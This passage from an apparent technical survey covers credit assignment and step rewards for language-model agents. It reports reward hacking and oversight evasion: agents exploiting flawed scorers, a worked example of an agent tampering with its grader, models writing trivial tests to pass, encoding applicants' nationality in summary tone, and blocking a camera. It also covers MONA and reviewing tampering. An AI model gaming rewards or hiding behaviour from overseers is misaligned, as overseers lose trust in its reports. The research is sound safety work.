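Retraining the scorer addresses a different weakness, which is that a scorer is least reliable on behaviour absent from its training data. Choudhury (2025) demonstrated this on ALFWorld in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, using a scorer that predicted the final result from the history and the next action. During training, the agent proposed alternative actions and learned to prefer the one with the higher prediction. After 400 training steps with the same scorer, the success rate began to fall, dropping from 82 to 70 percent, while the predicted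 score kept rising. The agent had moved towards actions that the scorer overrated. It wasn't simply collecting reward for extra steps, because the method compares alternatives at one point and does not add up ratings over a run.

In the main experiment, Choudhury collected 10,000 new runs in each round and retrained the scorer on them. The success rate rose from 64.9 percent to 73.9, 85.8 and finally 88.1 percent, although the last gain is only about three tasks. Choudhury also trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the agent began to exploit one. All their ratings rose together, so comparing them gave no warning, and the problem showed only in the true success rate.

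Retraining becomes harder as the agent improves, because failures become rare. Gao and colleagues therefore weight each outcome by how rare it is among attempts at the same problem. If seven of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of one eighth and the failure gets seven eighths, so the seven successes together count as much as the one failure.

### When the score itself is wrong

All these remedies rely on a correct terminal score, which is not guaranteed even in mathematics. In one run with doubled step ratings, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues found that the answer checker had begun to accept long, repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. They tried to detect the repetition and score such solutions 0, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which their detector missed.

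An agent with access to its own grader can do more damage. Suppose the agent in the mug task has a third option at step 3, which is to tamper with the checker so that it reports success whichever mug the agent holds. The agent chooses this 10 percent of the time, and washes or skips with a probability of 45 percent each. The recorded score has an expected value of 0.55 after the cupboard, 0.1 after the drawer and 0.325 at the start. The exact contributions are:

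| Run | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cupboard, idle, wash | 0.325 | +0.225 | 0 | +0.45 | 1 |
| drawer, idle, wash | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| drawer, idle, tamper | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0 | +0.9 | 1 |

Tampering after the wrong choice earns twice as much reward as washing the right mug. The predictor is correct here, because tampering raises the recorded score from an expected 0.1 to 1. Training on the recorded score alone would favour the same action, since the two reward schemes are return-equivalent. Good contributions remove noise, so the agent may learn to tamper in less training.

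Closing one loophole at a time may not solve this. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit a flawed scorer in three ways. When the researchers blocked two of them, the hacking shifted to the third. A correct reward suppressed the hacking, but it quickly resumed when the researchers restored the flawed reward.

### Step rewards from outcomes and from a separate standard

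Value differences, SPA's contributions and log-ratios all derive from final scores, so they inherit any errors in those scores and can reward tampering that raises the score. A person or a separate checker can instead judge whether a step is acceptable in itself, and can reject tampering even when the run passes.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on the final answer (outcome feedback) with feedback on the reasoning steps (process feedback) in school mathematics. Outcome feedback produced correct answers with relatively few labels, while process feedback, or an approximation of it, helped produce correct reasoning. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

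*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) collected such judgements on a large scale. People gave about 800,000 labels to the steps of 75,000 solutions. The paper notes that checking only the final answer sometimes misgrades a solution. PURE's scorer learned from these labels, yet the model it rewarded still ended up writing "Happy Birthday". Human judgement thus removes the dependence on the final score, but a network trained to imitate that judgement makes its own errors, which the agent can exploit.

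Developers are therefore looking for standards that a program can check. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label the steps of written proofs, treating every step before the first failure as correct. This produced 152,005 labels without human annotators, and a scorer trained on them did better than one trained the same way on human labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step scorers remain open to gaming, and proposes fixed rules that each operation must satisfy. Such rules catch only what someone has specified, so catching the tampering in the example would require a rule that forbids changes to the checker.

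For household tasks, *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a second model to judge whether each step made progress, based on written criteria such as searching a new place or picking up a needed object. One prompt tells the judge to consider the task and the earlier part of the record. Another shows the judge what happened afterwards and asks whether the step helped. Hindsight can correct a mistaken forecast, but it also lets a false success influence the judgement.

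### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this concern about hindsight by training each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The overseer must not use the action's observed consequences. Later rewards are never credited to earlier actions, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick at one step that earns reward at a later one.

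In the main experiment on MONA, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA and the same rewards, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

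In the second test, the agent summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then used the summary to decide on the loan. The test was designed so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent, but not the MONA agent, learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. In a simple grid world, the ordinary agent blocked a camera so that it could collect a reward twice, and the MONA agent did not.

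In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval of the summary with a value estimated by the continuation method. This value was the result a fixed copy of the model obtained when it continued from that point. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone, because the fixed model responded to it. Training each action only on its own contribution therefore does not prevent such exploits if the contribution is estimated from outcomes. If the agent in the mug task disabled the checker at step 1, an accurate predictor would immediately raise its forecast to 1, and that step would be rewarded.

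MONA has two main drawbacks. It does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that just returns the expected test outputs. Tampering at step 3 of the mug task is one such hack, because the false score arrives immediately and only a sufficiently negative approval could outweigh it. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer does not recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended improving monitoring first.

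### Large contributions as a warning

Accurate contributions credit a step that raises the score by tampering, which makes them dangerous for training but can also make them useful for review. In the tampering example, the suspicious step has by far the largest contribution. A reviewer with a record of 50 steps could start with the step where the predicted score jumped and ask whether that action should have had such an effect.

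The evidence for this use is indirect. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) tracks a model's confidence and correctness after every step of a mathematical solution, and uses the changes to find needless re-checking and steps that turn a right answer into a wrong one. Gao and colleagues' prefix-trained scorer also located wrong steps better than one trained on totals. These studies concern ordinary mistakes in mathematics, and neither includes a test of how often the largest contribution points to tampering inserted into successful runs. The modest accuracy on labelled agent failures suggests that a reviewer would have to read several steps around the one with the largest contribution.

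Honest steps can also produce jumps, such as when the agent finds the decisive document. The jump from tampering shrinks as tampering becomes more common. If the agent tampers 90 percent of the time at step 3, the expected score after the drawer is already 0.9, so tampering contributes only 0.1, and if it always tampers, the contribution is 0.

This conflicts with retraining, which fits the predictor to the agent's latest behaviour. Developers could retrain one predictor to train the agent and keep an older one for review. A predictor from before the agent learned to tamper would still forecast 0 after the drawer, so a recorded score of 1 would stand out however often it happened. Its forecasts for other new behaviour would be less reliable, which would add false alarms. Reviewers could reduce these false alarms by using an independent judge of steps and looking first at steps with large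 contributions that the judge rates as useless or forbidden.
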